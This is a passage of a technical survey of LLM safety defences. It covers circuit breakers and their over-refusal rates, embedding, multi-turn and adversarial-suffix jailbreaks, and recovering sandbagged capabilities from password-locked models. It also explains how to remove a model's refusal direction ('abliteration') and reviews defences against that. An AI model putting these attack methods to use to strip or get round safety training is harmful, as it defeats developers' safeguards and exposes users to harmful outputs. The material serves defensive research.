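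Over-refusal is harder to judge. Zou and colleagues used 500 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Llama-3's refusal rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2%, still far below the 20.6% they measured for Claude 3 Opus. *Breaking Circuit Breakers* (full version on the website of the research group Confirm Labs) reports a rise from 4% to 38.5% on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts designed to trigger refusals.

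The two figures are compatible, because few WildChat conversations come near a forbidden subject. In the discussion of the post, a co-author reported that the model refused to help a Covid patient who asked for treatment "without breaking the law". It seemed more sensitive to suspicious words than the original Llama-3. Another commenter pointed out that it also correctly refused harmful requests that contained no suspicious words, so it was doing more than matching words.

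Because refusals of harmless prompts also rose, some of the improvement on HarmBench may come from the model refusing requests more readily. A comparison with another defence is therefore fair only if both refuse about as many harmless prompts.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) is more favourable to circuit breakers. On Llama-3-8B, they had the lowest over-refusal rate of five defences, at 16.5%, while the others ranged from 20.0% to 39.5%. On Mistral, their rate was 27.0%, compared with 8.5% for the paper's own method. Circuit breakers clearly raise over-refusal on some prompts, but other defences may raise it more.

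### From 9.6% to 100%

The embedding attack had success rates of 9.6% and 15.7%. These looked like strong evidence that circuit breakers would resist text attacks, because resistance to all embeddings would imply resistance to all text.

In July 2024, Leo Schwinn and Simon Geisler repeated this test on Llama-3 and Mistral with a modified attack. The attack succeeded on 100% of requests for each model.

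The original figures weren't miscalculated. A failed attack can mean either that no successful input exists or that the search didn't find one. If S is the share of requests for which some allowed input gets a harmful answer, then

measured attack success rate ≤ S

provided the judge makes no mistakes. So 9.6% meant "at least 9.6%". A measured 100% settles the matter for the requests tested, because S can't be higher and no later test can bring it down.

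The high robustness to embedding attacks was also a warning sign. An attacker who can set embeddings directly has thousands of continuous numbers to adjust at each position, and earlier research had found language models very vulnerable to this. Image recognition researchers had learned to treat unusually high robustness as a reason to check whether the attack was working properly. Chen and colleagues distrusted the good results of randomised defences for the same reason.

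Schwinn and Geisler's result removes the evidence that circuit breakers are better than other defences against an attacker with this access. It doesn't show that circuit breakers are worse, because the attack also broke the other models tested.

How much this matters depends on whether the model is hosted or open-weight. Zou and colleagues had already called the embedding attack an "unrealistically strong threat model", and Schwinn and Geisler agreed that the access it requires is unrealistic for a hosted model. That access is realistic for an open-weight model, but an attacker who has it can also change the weights.

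A successful attack on a model's embeddings also doesn't prove that a text attack exists. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025), which proposes a similar defence, still describes circuit breaking as effective against many attacks on the input text but less effective against those on the embeddings. A few months later, Nasr and colleagues reached a 100% attack success rate against circuit breakers on HarmBench using text alone.

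Schwinn and Geisler later co-authored a broader critique with Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) argues that small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable judges can make it impossible to compare attacks and defences fairly. For example, the attack success rates published for circuit breakers between 2024 and 2025 ranged from 0% to 100%, mostly because the attacks differed.

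### Do all attacks lead to the same activations?

The claim that harmful answers need certain activations has some support. When Zou and colleagues gave the original and the rerouted Llama-3 the opening words of a harmful answer, the two models' activations diverged sharply from layer 10 onwards, before the rerouted model had generated any words. Zou and colleagues also trained probes to tell the circuit breaker set from the retain set. These probes stopped most attacks in their tests, so harmful answers produced by different attacks must have something in common internally.

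Circuit breakers can offer only modest protection against attacks spread over a conversation. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) found that an automated, text-only attack over several turns succeeded 54.2% of the time against Llama-3 with circuit breakers and 64.2% without them. Much of this reduction came from two of the ten harmful tasks, and on one task the attack succeeded more often against the model with circuit breakers than against the original.

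To find out why, they took five harmful answers that the circuit-breaker model had given in such conversations. They ran each answer through the model twice, once after the original conversation and once after a single direct request for the same thing, and compared the activations on the answer's tokens. The activations lay near those for the circuit breaker set after the direct request, but after the conversation they mostly overlapped with those for the retain set, which the training had left unchanged.

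The words of the answer were identical in both runs, so the representation of a harmful answer depends on how someone obtained it. This contradicts the premise that made the method attack-agnostic. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found this dependence with an MLP probe, which identified harmful text with 99.9% accuracy in single exchanges but generally labelled fewer of the answer's tokens as harmful when it was given more of the conversation.

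The format of separate turns had little to do with the effect, since putting the same conversation into one long prompt produced almost the same activations. The effect seems to come from the earlier text.

This explanation has weaknesses. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may detect some other difference between short exchanges and long conversations, and they analysed only five conversations from one type of attack. But whatever the probe measures, the rerouting did not stop the model from writing the harmful answers.

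Zou and colleagues said they had focused on single exchanges, so a defender of circuit breakers could argue that the method is sound and the training set was incomplete. I expect that adding harmful multi-turn conversations to the training set would help, but developers would then have to anticipate the kinds of context an attacker might use, and the method's main attraction was that it removed this need.

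### How far the training examples reach

Zou and colleagues wrote that developers only need to cover "a well defined set" of harmful outputs rather than find every dangerous input. They tested this by dividing their training data into six categories of harm and training a separate model on each. Each model resisted attacks well in its own category. In other categories, how well the Llama-3 models resisted attacks depended largely on how close the category was to the training data. Training on broad categories such as illegal activities generalised better than training on narrow ones such as cybercrime. Mistral was less sensitive to the choice of training category.

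Translating requests into other languages was a less effective attack. When Zou and colleagues tested six languages, including Zulu and Guarani, the success rates against the rerouted Llama-3 were between 2.9% and 5.0%. For Mistral they ranged from 3.7% in Zulu to 12.8% in Thai.

Circuit-breaker training generalises beyond its examples, but nobody can say in advance how far. A developer worried about a new kind of harm has to add examples of it and test again, much as with a text classifier. Full coverage is also hard to define, because the same paragraph about explosives could come from a chemistry lesson or a bomb manual.

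### A capability behind a lock

The remaining claim is that rerouted activations can't produce harmful answers. The embedding results don't test this cleanly, because the successful inputs may have either avoided the rerouting or produced a harmful answer despite it. A separate line of research tests the claim more directly by hiding a harmless capability and trying to recover it.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes how to build such a test. Researchers fine-tune a model to give strong answers when the prompt contains a password and to imitate a weaker model when it doesn't. Most of the weak examples contain a wrong password, so the model has to learn the right one. The researchers then know what the model can do and can measure how much of that ability a method recovers without the password.

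In August 2026, Le, Tan and Williams-King, in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, used fixed edits of activations for this purpose. Their edit gives every activation at a chosen layer the same component along one direction. They measured

recovery = (accuracy after the edit − locked accuracy) / (unlocked accuracy − locked accuracy)

If a model scores 10% when locked and 90% when unlocked, an edit that raises its score to 50% recovers half the difference. On eleven models with an ordinary password lock, the edit recovered between 94% and 101% of the difference. It was about as effective as fine-tuning, although it changed no weights.

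Adding representation rerouting to a locked model reduced the edit's recovery from 99% to −11%, meaning the edit made the model slightly worse. More flexible fixed edits recovered no more than 2%. One of these, an affine map, made the locked model's activations closely resemble the unlocked model's, with almost no error along the direction that had controlled the ordinary lock. Even fine-tuning recovered at most 19%.

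Here rerouting protected against an attacker with access to the activations, which ordinary fine-tuning had not done. Le and colleagues explain that the model repeats the rerouting on every run, so its later layers undo a fixed edit made in an earlier layer. That can't be the whole explanation, because the weights of an ordinary lock also act on every run. Rerouting probably also withstands the edit because it is spread over many layers and varies with the input, while the edit is the same for every input.

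The model still had the capability, which Le and colleagues describe as "gated, not destroyed". With the password, the model's accuracy was within 0.04 of its normal level, and removing the added rerouting weights restored the ordinary lock. The researchers claim resistance only to the fixed edits they tested, and note that embedding attacks fitted to each input break circuit breakers.

They also found that the choice of measure could reverse the result, because rerouting damages the model's writing and a test of a single answer letter can't detect that. On a circuit-broken model released by other researchers, their edit seemed to recover 89% of the capability when measured only by which answer letter the model favoured. When they let the model write freely, much of the text was incoherent, and the edit coherently recovered only 35% of the gap.

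Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, showed in November that simpler methods can work on released circuit-broken models. They tested two versions of Mistral, a base model and one tuned to follow instructions:

| Method | Base model, accuracy | Instruction-tuned model, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
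| Supplying the start of the answer | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| Fine-tuning small added matrices | 55.2% | 34.0% |

If the questions have four options, as is usual in tests of hazardous knowledge, guessing would score 25%, so the instruction-tuned model revealed little. The base model revealed a lot, in one case under an attack that changed only the text. Le and colleagues saw their own model resist fine-tuning, but not every circuit-broken model does, and a defence that withstands edits to the model's activations can still fail against a carefully worded prompt.

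## Adding and removing the refusal direction

Ordinary refusal seems to depend on a much simpler mechanism than circuit breakers, which change activations throughout a network in ways that vary with the text. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found in each of 13 open-weight chat models a single direction that strongly influences whether the model refuses. Removing this direction from the activations largely ended refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones.

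### One direction in 13 models

The models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For each model, Arditi and colleagues recorded activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. If m₁ and m₀ are the mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions at one layer and token position, the difference in means is

r = m₁ − m₀

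Each layer and position gives a different r. Arditi and colleagues kept the one that worked best on a separate set of prompts with little change to the model's answers to harmless requests.

They then ran two tests. For the removal test they used 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a standard collection, and applied directional ablation at every layer and token position:

h′ = h − (r̂·h) r̂

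Here r̂ is r scaled to length 1. The addition test used 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca, a set of everyday requests, with r added at every token position of one layer. Without an edit, the models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and typically answered the harmless ones. Removing the direction led them to answer harmful instructions, and adding it led them to refuse harmless ones. For example, with r added, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

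The log-odds of refusal, log(p/(1 − p)), give an idea of the size of the effect. Here p is the probability that the answer begins with a typical refusal word. These are averages over the small sets of prompts used to choose r:

| Model | Harmful prompts, r removed | Harmless prompts, r added |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | −14.4 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3 8B | −9.7 | 7.7 |
| Llama-2 7B | −5.3 | 5.9 |
| Qwen 72B | −4.2 | 1.9 |
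| Llama-3 70B | −7.8 | 0.1 |

The weakest of the 13 removal results was Qwen 72B's score of −4.2, which still corresponds to a refusal probability of about 1.4%. Addition worked less evenly. Llama-3 70B's score of 0.1 corresponds to a refusal probability of about 53%, and the selection rule had required this score to be above zero.

Later tests on other prompts confirm the removal result. Before the edit, Llama-3-8B complied with 3.8% of plain harmful requests. After removing the direction, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, measured an attack success rate of 84–86% on JailbreakBench. For models from five other families, the average attack success rate over JailbreakBench and HarmBench ranged from 66.5% to 90.7%.

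A model that has stopped refusing doesn't always give a harmful answer. When Arditi and colleagues asked an edited Gemma 7B for a tutorial on making a bomb, it described something close to a bath bomb. This is why they scored safety separately from refusal.

Removing the direction did little other damage. Llama-3 70B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, went from 79.9% to 79.8%, and its score on school mathematics went from 91.2% to 90.8%. TruthfulQA was the only test on which all 13 models scored lower, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. It includes questions about conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss.

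### A control that works both ways

A developer who wants more refusals can add a multiple of r to the activations. Anyone else who can edit the activations can find r with the same two sets of prompts, then subtract it or project it out. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model, and Arditi and colleagues estimate that removing refusal from a 70-billion-parameter model costs under $5 of computing.

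People who can only write text may also be able to reduce the component along r. When Arditi and colleagues added an adversarial suffix to 128 harmful instructions on Qwen 1.8B, the component fell to about its level on harmless instructions, while a random suffix of the same length left it high. With the adversarial suffix, the attention heads that contribute most to this component shifted their attention from the instruction to the suffix. The experiment tested one suffix on one small model, so it shows only that the effect can happen.

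### What the projection leaves behind

The component along r̂ is zero by construction, and because the edit runs at every layer, later layers can't restore it.

The other components may still carry a refusal signal, since the algebra doesn't rule this out. The vector r comes from one layer, and at other layers the mean activations on harmful and harmless requests may differ along other directions. Even at r's own layer, edits made earlier in the network have changed the activations, so the means there may now differ along a new direction.

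Llama 2 provides evidence of such a remaining signal. After the direction was removed, the attack success rate on 159 HarmBench requests was 79.9% for the 7-billion-parameter version without a system prompt, but 22.6% with its default system prompt, which tells the model to avoid harmful content. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the rates were 62.9% and 4.4%. Since the component along r̂ was zero throughout, the safety instructions must have affected the answers by another route. Qwen 7B showed no such effect, with a rate of 79.2% under its own system prompt and 75.5% under Llama 2's. The system prompt, an ordinary text control, therefore restored much of the safety that the edit had removed from Llama 2, though anyone running the weights can leave it out.

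The edited models also still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, measured the distance between the mean activations for harmful and harmless requests near the end of the network ("abliteration" is a popular name for removing the refusal direction). In Llama-2-7B, the removal reduced this distance from 112.0 to 83.3, while the refusal rate fell from 100% to 20.7%. Because the means still differ, the LEACE theorem implies that some linear predictor can identify harmful requests from the activations better than a constant guess.

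### Refusal as a concept to erase

The projection also erases a concept, and it is the same edit as LEACE when the activations meet the conditions Gaintseva and colleagues gave, which are mean zero and uncorrelated components of variance 1. It erases the concept "this request is harmful", because r is computed by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, not refusals with answers. If a model's refusals depend on that concept, a guarantee that no linear predictor can recover it helps the attacker.

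Gaintseva and colleagues proved a companion result for subtracting the component twice:

h′ = h − 2(r̂·h) r̂

Under the same assumptions, this is the smallest affine edit that reverses the sign of every covariance between the activation and the label. To a linear reader, harmful requests then look on average like harmless ones did before, and vice versa.

Real activations don't have mean zero, and this matters in practice. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, argue that the component along r has meaning only relative to a reference point, which need not be zero. Suppose the component averages 5 on harmless requests and 9 on harmful ones. Projection sets it to 0, a value that may be far from anything the later layers normally receive. Their edit instead uses the harmless mean as the reference point:

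h′ = h − (r̂·h) r̂ + (r̂·m₀) r̂ + αr

With α = 0 the component becomes 5 for every prompt, and with α = 1 it becomes 9.

Marshall and colleagues tested this on ten models. In one of them, a recurrent network from the RWKV family, plain projection produced gibberish, while the affine edit with α = 0 produced fluent answers to harmful requests. The two edits differ only by a constant vector, so they erase the same linear information, and guaranteeing that erasure doesn't guarantee that the model will still produce coherent text.

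In preliminary experiments, replacing the projection with LEACE did not improve control over refusals and often made it worse. LEACE is "optimal" in the sense that it makes the smallest average change to the activations, which is a different goal from controlling what the model does.

With α = 1, the affine edit could also guarantee by construction that no prompt, including a suffix like the one used on Qwen, can lower the refusal component at the edited layer. But the model would then refuse harmless requests too. When Marshall and colleagues set α = 1, Llama 3 refused to give advice about changing careers. To restrict the edit to harmful requests, a developer needs a way to detect them, and the guarantee then covers only the requests detected.

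### Harmfulness, refusal and tools

Arditi and colleagues left open whether their direction represents refusal, harm or danger, and it might have no simple interpretation. Several later papers have argued that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. *Knowing without Acting* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) estimated one direction for recognising harm and another for refusing, in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The two were nearly opposite in early layers, with a cosine similarity of about −0.9, and about as unrelated as random vectors in deep layers.

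In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work by Zhao and colleagues that also separated harmfulness from refusal, and three papers that found refusal spread over several directions. But in their own experiments, the harm and refusal directions were closely aligned, with similarities of 0.76 to 0.97 of the highest value that estimation error would allow. Rodríguez and colleagues defined the directions by comparing mean activations, whereas Wu and colleagues trained classifiers and switched off the attention heads most involved in refusal to isolate the signal of harm. How separate harmfulness and refusal look therefore seems to depend on how researchers define the directions, as Lee and colleagues found for linear representations generally.

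Stronger evidence against a single fixed mechanism comes from models that can use tools, such as a program that sends email. In September 2026, Rodríguez and colleagues gave eight open-weight models the same harmful requests in two settings. In one, the model could only reply in text. In the other, it had tools and an instruction to carry out the request. Every model refused less often with tools. The drop ranged from 15.5 percentage points for Gemma-4-12B to 84.4 for Llama-3.1-8B, which went from refusing 94.1% of requests to 9.6%. Showing the model the tools but telling it to answer in prose accounted for 23% to 88% of the drop, depending on the model and the system prompt.

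The models still had information about whether requests were harmful when they had tools. A harm direction calculated from conversations separated harmful from benign requests in the tool setting with an AUROC of 0.758–0.913. But the harm directions calculated in the two settings had cosine similarities of only 0.22 to 0.71. At the same measured level of harm, the models refused less often when they had tools, especially for requests that looked only mildly harmful.

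Refusal was also easier to break in the tool setting. With the same search budget, GCG broke 83% of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals there and none in conversation. A weaker ablation was also enough to end refusals in the tool setting, although Rodríguez and colleagues call that result only suggestive because the direction they removed may fit one setting better than the other. A program checked for the harmful tool call, while a language model judged compliance in the conversations, but this difference in scoring is unlikely to explain an 84-point drop. Strengthening refusal along a direction found in chat may therefore not protect an agent.

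### Longer refusals

If refusal is easy to remove because it depends on one direction, developers could try to spread it out. Abu Shairah and colleagues suspected that short, formulaic refusals such as "I cannot help with that" produce a concentrated signal. They fine-tuned three models on 4,289 harmful prompts with longer refusals, each containing a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and an ethical reason. The training data also included 5,711 ordinary requests with helpful answers. They then removed the refusal direction, recalculated for each fine-tuned model, and measured refusals on 550 harmful questions:

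| Model | Original, before and after removal | Longer refusals, before and after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100% → 20.7% | 100% → 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 93.1% → 15.1% | 100% → 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 93.8% → 13.6% | 100% → 96.7% |

The original models lost 78 to 80 points, and the fine-tuned ones lost at most 9.1. A second judge gave similar results, with a lowest refusal rate of 89.3%.

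The training reduced MMLU scores by 0.6 to 1.3 points and made the models somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Users also have to read longer refusals. Removing the direction damaged the fine-tuned models more than the originals, which leaves an attacker with a less capable model. Llama-2-7B's MMLU score, for example, fell from 46.4% to 41.8%, and about a tenth of its answers became incoherent.

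Abu Shairah and colleagues conclude that longer refusals spread the signal over many dimensions, because removing the direction reduced the distance between the harmful and harmless means less in the fine-tuned models. Their Llama figures don't fit this explanation well. After removal, the distance was 61.0 in the fine-tuned model and 83.3 in the original, yet the fine-tuned model refused far more often. Another possibility is that a model trained to begin with a neutral overview no longer has to signal refusal as strongly before its first word, where this attack measures the direction. There is no proof that the defence holds, and the tests covered only the removal of a single direction.

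### Decoys and a theorem

Muhamed and colleagues try to keep attackers from measuring the refusal direction accurately. Their method, decoy direction optimization (DDO), rewrites a few little-used MLP units so that harmful prompts produce a large extra signal at right angles to the refusal direction. An attacker who calculates a difference in means then finds mostly this decoy signal.

This defence comes with a theorem. For an attacker who removes one direction, it gives the bound

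overlap ≤ (refusal signal outside the decoy) / (decoy strength − total signal outside the decoy)

The overlap is the cosine between the removed direction and the closest direction that carries refusal. The bound applies if the decoy is exactly at right angles to refusal and stronger than everything else in the difference. If the difference contains only a decoy of strength 30 and a refusal signal of strength 3, the overlap is at most 3/27, or about 0.11. The same argument covers attackers who remove several directions at once, but the decoy then needs several strong directions too. With a fixed budget, each of k equally strong decoy directions can have at most 1/√k of the strength possible for a single one.

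Projecting out the attacker's direction can remove refusal even when that direction overlaps only slightly with the refusal direction. In the example, the attacker calculates the direction (3, 30), with refusal in the first coordinate. Projecting it out of a vector containing only the refusal signal, (3, 0), leaves about (2.97, −0.30), which is nearly all of it. But projecting it out of (3, 30), the signal that harmful prompts actually produce at this layer, leaves (0, 0), because that signal lies entirely along the attacker's direction. Removing the exact difference in means always makes the two means equal, however strong the decoy is.

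The defence can still work, because edits at earlier layers change what the decoy units receive. If the decoy weakens while the refusal signal remains, later activations are closer to (3, 0). DDO's training also simulates the attack and rewards the model for maintaining its behaviour during it. Because this protection comes from training, only tests can show how strong it is.

DDO worked well against the standard attack, which removes one direction, but much less well against an adaptive one. On Llama-3-8B, it cut the standard attack's average success rate from 85.1% to 1.8%, and the rate stayed below 10% on all six main models. When the attacker measured the direction again after each removal, for up to eight rounds, the rate on Llama-3-8B reached 65%. Muhamed and colleagues state that their theorem doesn't cover this attack, because each removal changes the activations. Other defences did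 about as badly against it, with success rates as high as 58% for representation bending and 75% for circuit breakers, which had allowed only 1.1% under the standard attack. An automated search for the most effective weight edit succeeded 18% of the time against DDO, compared with 88.7% without a defence and 1.3% with representation bending.

Applying DDO takes about two minutes on one chip for each setting tried. On Llama-3-8B, it lowered the MMLU score from 68.1% to 66.8% and the share of harmless but suspicious-sounding prompts that the model answered from 94.8% to 91.6%. It helped less against jailbreaks that rely on meaning, such as PAIR, whose success rate fell from 55.1% to 37.5%.

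### Hiding the signal

Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, replaces the refusal signal in the residual stream with small random vectors and adjusts the later layers so that they respond as before. The evidence for this method is thin. After the refusal direction was removed, the average refusal score for Llama-3-8B was 7.8 with the defence and 5.7 without it. If these scores are log-odds, as their range suggests, the undefended model was still refusing almost everything, so the attack had barely worked. The attack did work on Gemma-2-9B, where the defence raised the score from −16.0 to −1.3, which still means more compliance than refusal. The defence also cut Gemma's accuracy on school mathematics from 56.2% to 33.6%. Truong tested one type of attack and offers no proof of robustness.

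A defence from November 2026, *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), trains the model so that activations on harmful and benign prompts overlap along the refusal direction. At each chosen layer, training reduces

(difference between the two average components)² / (sum of their variances)

If the components average 9 and 5 and each has variance 1, the squared difference between the means divided by the sum of the variances is 16/2 = 8. If this ratio reached zero, the two mean activations would coincide, and no linear classifier could predict harmfulness from the activations at that layer and position better than a constant guess. Brugere and colleagues point out that applying LEACE alone would remove refusal along with the signal, so their training also rewards the model for reproducing its original refusals and its answers to benign prompts.

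The model then has to carry the information in some other form. It might store it nonlinearly, which would defeat the purpose of concept scrubbing but suits INSEP, or the information might move to other layers or token positions. Monitoring may also become harder, because a linear probe on the same activations would lose the signal too.

Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six other defences on eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. They used five attacks, including removal of the difference in means, the affine edit and removal of several directions. The attacker could choose the layer and strength of the edit, and could estimate the direction from prompts the defender never saw. INSEP had the best average score on a measure that combines safety with answer quality. It was tested more broadly than the other defences in this group, but no theorem guarantees its robustness.

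All three of these 2026 defences depend on the attacker having only the protected weights. If the original model is already public, an attacker can remove the refusal direction from that copy. None of the three papers includes a test of its defence against an attacker who fine-tunes the model.

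## What has been proved about activation steering

Steering that makes a model safer can also make it less useful. In *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) proved a lower bound on how well a steered model behaves and an upper bound on how often it answers unrelated questions correctly.

### A lower bound on good behaviour

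The theorem treats an answer as a single token that is either aligned, such as the start of a refusal, or misaligned. The behaviour score B is the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one, so it runs from −1 to 1. Steering adds a vector of length 1, multiplied by a coefficient c, at several layers. Wolf and colleagues make three assumptions:

1. Steering moves the activation at the last layer by a distance proportional to the coefficient, λc.
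2. That movement raises the score of every aligned answer relative to every misaligned one, by at least Δ per unit of distance.
3. On questions unrelated to the behaviour, the movement raises and lowers the scores of the likeliest answers at random, with variance σ² per unit of distance.

If B₀ is the behaviour score without steering, the first two assumptions give

B ≥ tanh(Δλc + arctanh B₀)

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. It is nearly straight near zero, so the paper describes alignment as growing linearly with the size of the vector.

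The proof uses the fact that a token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its unembedding score. If steering widens the score gap between every aligned answer and every misaligned one by at least Δλc, it multiplies the odds of an aligned answer by at least e^(Δλc). Converting these odds back into B gives Δλc/2 inside the tanh. The paper's appendix also arrives at this factor of 1/2, but the theorem in the main text omits it. The factor is correct, so reaching a given value of B takes up to twice as much steering as the main text implies.

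For any prompt, a large enough coefficient c brings the bound arbitrarily close to 1. Wolf and colleagues present this as a guarantee of an aligned response under any adversarial attack. But the attacker acts after the developer has chosen c, and a stronger attack lowers B₀. For example, an attack that makes aligned answers a hundred times less likely cancels steering that raises their likelihood by the same factor.

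The numbers in this table are invented for illustration and assume Δλ = 1. Without steering, the model has a 10% chance of giving an aligned answer under the weaker attack and a 0.1% chance under the stronger one. The last column applies the helpfulness bound explained below to a question that the unsteered model answers correctly 80% of the time.

| Coefficient c | Aligned answers, weaker attack (at least) | Aligned answers, stronger attack (at least) | Correct answers to an unrelated question (at most) |
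|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.1% | 88.9% |
| 2.5 | 57.5% | 1.2% | 81.8% |
| 6.8 | 99.0% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
| 11.5 | 99.99% | 99.0% | 31.3% |

A single coefficient can cover every attack only if there is a limit to how low an attack can push B₀, and the theorem does not establish one. The values of λ and Δ also depend on the prompt, so an attacker could look for a prompt that makes them small.

Wolf and colleagues observed that the last activation moves in proportion to the steering coefficient c only while c is small. Llama models also rescale the last activation to a standard length before unembedding, so steering can't move it without limit. A second version of the theorem allows some misaligned answers to be on the wrong side, provided they start with low probability, but it holds only up to a maximum coefficient because steering also makes those answers more likely.

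### Testing the assumptions

The result depends mostly on the second assumption, and the evidence for it is weak. The assumption concerns the smallest gap between any aligned and any misaligned answer, but Wolf and colleagues measured the distance between the centres of the two groups. They formed the groups from the 40 most likely tokens with steering and the 40 most likely without it. Tokens that steering had promoted therefore counted as aligned in one model and misaligned in the other, which made some separation almost inevitable.

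Their direct estimates of Δλ were about 0.1 to 0.4, while fitting the tanh curve to the model's behaviour gave 0.5 to 3. They attribute the difference to the direct estimate covering the whole range of coefficients, when behaviour changes mostly within a narrower part of it.

The behaviour followed the predicted curve. The experiments used vectors from 128 pairs of contrasting texts to steer the base version of Llama 2 13B towards harmless and non-racist answers, and the chat version towards harmful and racist ones. A coefficient of 2.5 was enough to change the sign of the behaviour score in every case. The tests used 100 harmful instructions and 100 racist statements but no jailbreaks, so they provide little evidence on whether the guarantee covers every attack.

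For harmful instructions, the model always picked its most likely next token, so its answer to each one flipped at some coefficient. The smooth curve is an average over instructions that flipped at different coefficients. A coefficient that looks suitable on the curve will still produce the wrong kind of answer to some instructions.

Other behaviours may be harder to steer. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that the effect of steering varies a lot with the concept, the prompt template, the dataset and the layer. It hypothesises that steering is more reliable where the two sets of activations used to compute the vector are well separated, an idea similar to the margin Δ.

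### What steering costs

Helpfulness in the second theorem is the probability of a correct answer to a question unrelated to the steered behaviour. If the model is right with probability P₀ before steering, then

P ≤ P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀) · a · (1 + k²c²/2))

Here k measures how much random noise steering adds to the scores, and a, between 0 and 1, measures how loose the bound is. The table uses k = 0.5 and a = 0.5. Random noise raises the scores of some wrong answers and lowers others, but the exponential makes the gains larger than the losses, so wrong answers gain probability overall. For small c the effect grows with c². The bound holds with probability 1 − 2/T over the noise, where T is the number of likely answers considered, so the probability is 80% for ten answers and 50% for four.

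Wolf and colleagues conclude that a small vector can improve alignment with little loss of helpfulness, because the gain grows linearly with the vector's size and the loss grows quadratically. The theorems don't quite prove this. Their upper bound on helpfulness can show that steering must reduce it, but only a lower bound could show that the reduction is small. In the table, the upper bound at c = 2.5 is still above the model's initial 80%, so it doesn't show any loss there.

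The measurements support the conclusion better. On multiple-choice questions about international law, medical genetics and computer science, the probability of the correct answer fell along a curve like the predicted one and approached chance (25%). At c = 2.5 the loss was still moderate. Scores on a programming test also peaked near c = 0, and results with Llama 3.1 8B were similar.

A newer theorem shows what happens as steering gets stronger. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyse a simplified model in which every token belongs to one concept and the model has learned its training data perfectly. Let M(z) be the average log-probability of token z in contexts that express the target concept, minus its average in contexts that don't. Steering with strength α then makes the probability of z proportional to

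p(z) · e^(αM(z))

A token gains probability as long as its M is above the current probability-weighted average of M. Steering keeps raising that average, so a token can gain probability at first and then lose it. Suppose three tokens have M = 2, 1 and −1 and start at 10%, 30% and 60%. At α = 1 they have about 42%, 46% and 12%. At α = 3 the first has about 87% and the second has fallen to about 13%.

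As steering strength increases, the probability of most tokens therefore rises, peaks and declines, and only the tokens with the highest M keep becoming more likely. Tokens outside the target concept peak earlier than those within it, which leaves a range of strengths where steering favours the concept and the text still has some variety. Taimeskhanov and colleagues confirmed their predictions on eleven language models. The peak differs between contexts, so they suggest adapting the strength to the prompt. At very large strengths, almost all the probability is on very few tokens. If it is all on one token that begins a refusal, B is close to 1 even though the model is useless.

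### An edit that vanishes on harmless prompts

Both analyses assume that the same vector goes into every prompt. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, instead calculate the vector from the activation it will change, so that it is close to zero for harmless prompts. The edit is

h′ = h + s · A P h

where s is the strength and A and P are matrices. P comes from a large set of harmless prompts. It removes every direction in which their activations vary or have any size and keeps the rest, which mathematicians call the null space. For a harmless activation in the set, P h = 0, so the edit does nothing. The same is true of any weighted sum of such activations, because P is linear. These sums make up the span of the harmless data. The matrix A comes from a regression that tries to turn P h into the refusal vector r for each harmful training prompt.

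Suppose activations have three numbers and the third is always 0 for harmless prompts. P then keeps only the third number. If a harmful training prompt has the activation (1, 2, 4), the regression can learn to add r times a quarter of the third number, so this prompt receives exactly r. A harmless prompt at (5, −3, 0) receives nothing, even if it wasn't in the training data.

This guarantees that steering preserves the model's usefulness when the activations lie in the span at every edited layer and position. In that case, the model's answer is exactly the same as the unsteered model's, at any steering strength.

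The guarantee gives no protection against new attacks, because the steering depends only on where an activation lies. A harmful request at (2, 1, 0) also receives no steering, and one at (2, 1, 0.4) receives only a tenth of the refusal vector r. An attacker therefore needs a harmful request whose activations resemble those of harmless requests. This may be feasible, because Bullwinkel and colleagues found harmful answers in long conversations whose activations mostly overlapped with those of harmless text. A harmless prompt at (1, 1, 4), meanwhile, receives the full refusal vector.

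The null space used in practice is also only approximate. Sheng and colleagues used about 14,000 harmless prompts, and each Llama-3.1-8B activation has only 4,096 numbers, so there may be no direction in which all the harmless activations are exactly zero. They treat the 60% of directions in which these activations are smallest as the null space. The edit on harmless prompts is then small, and it grows with the steering strength.

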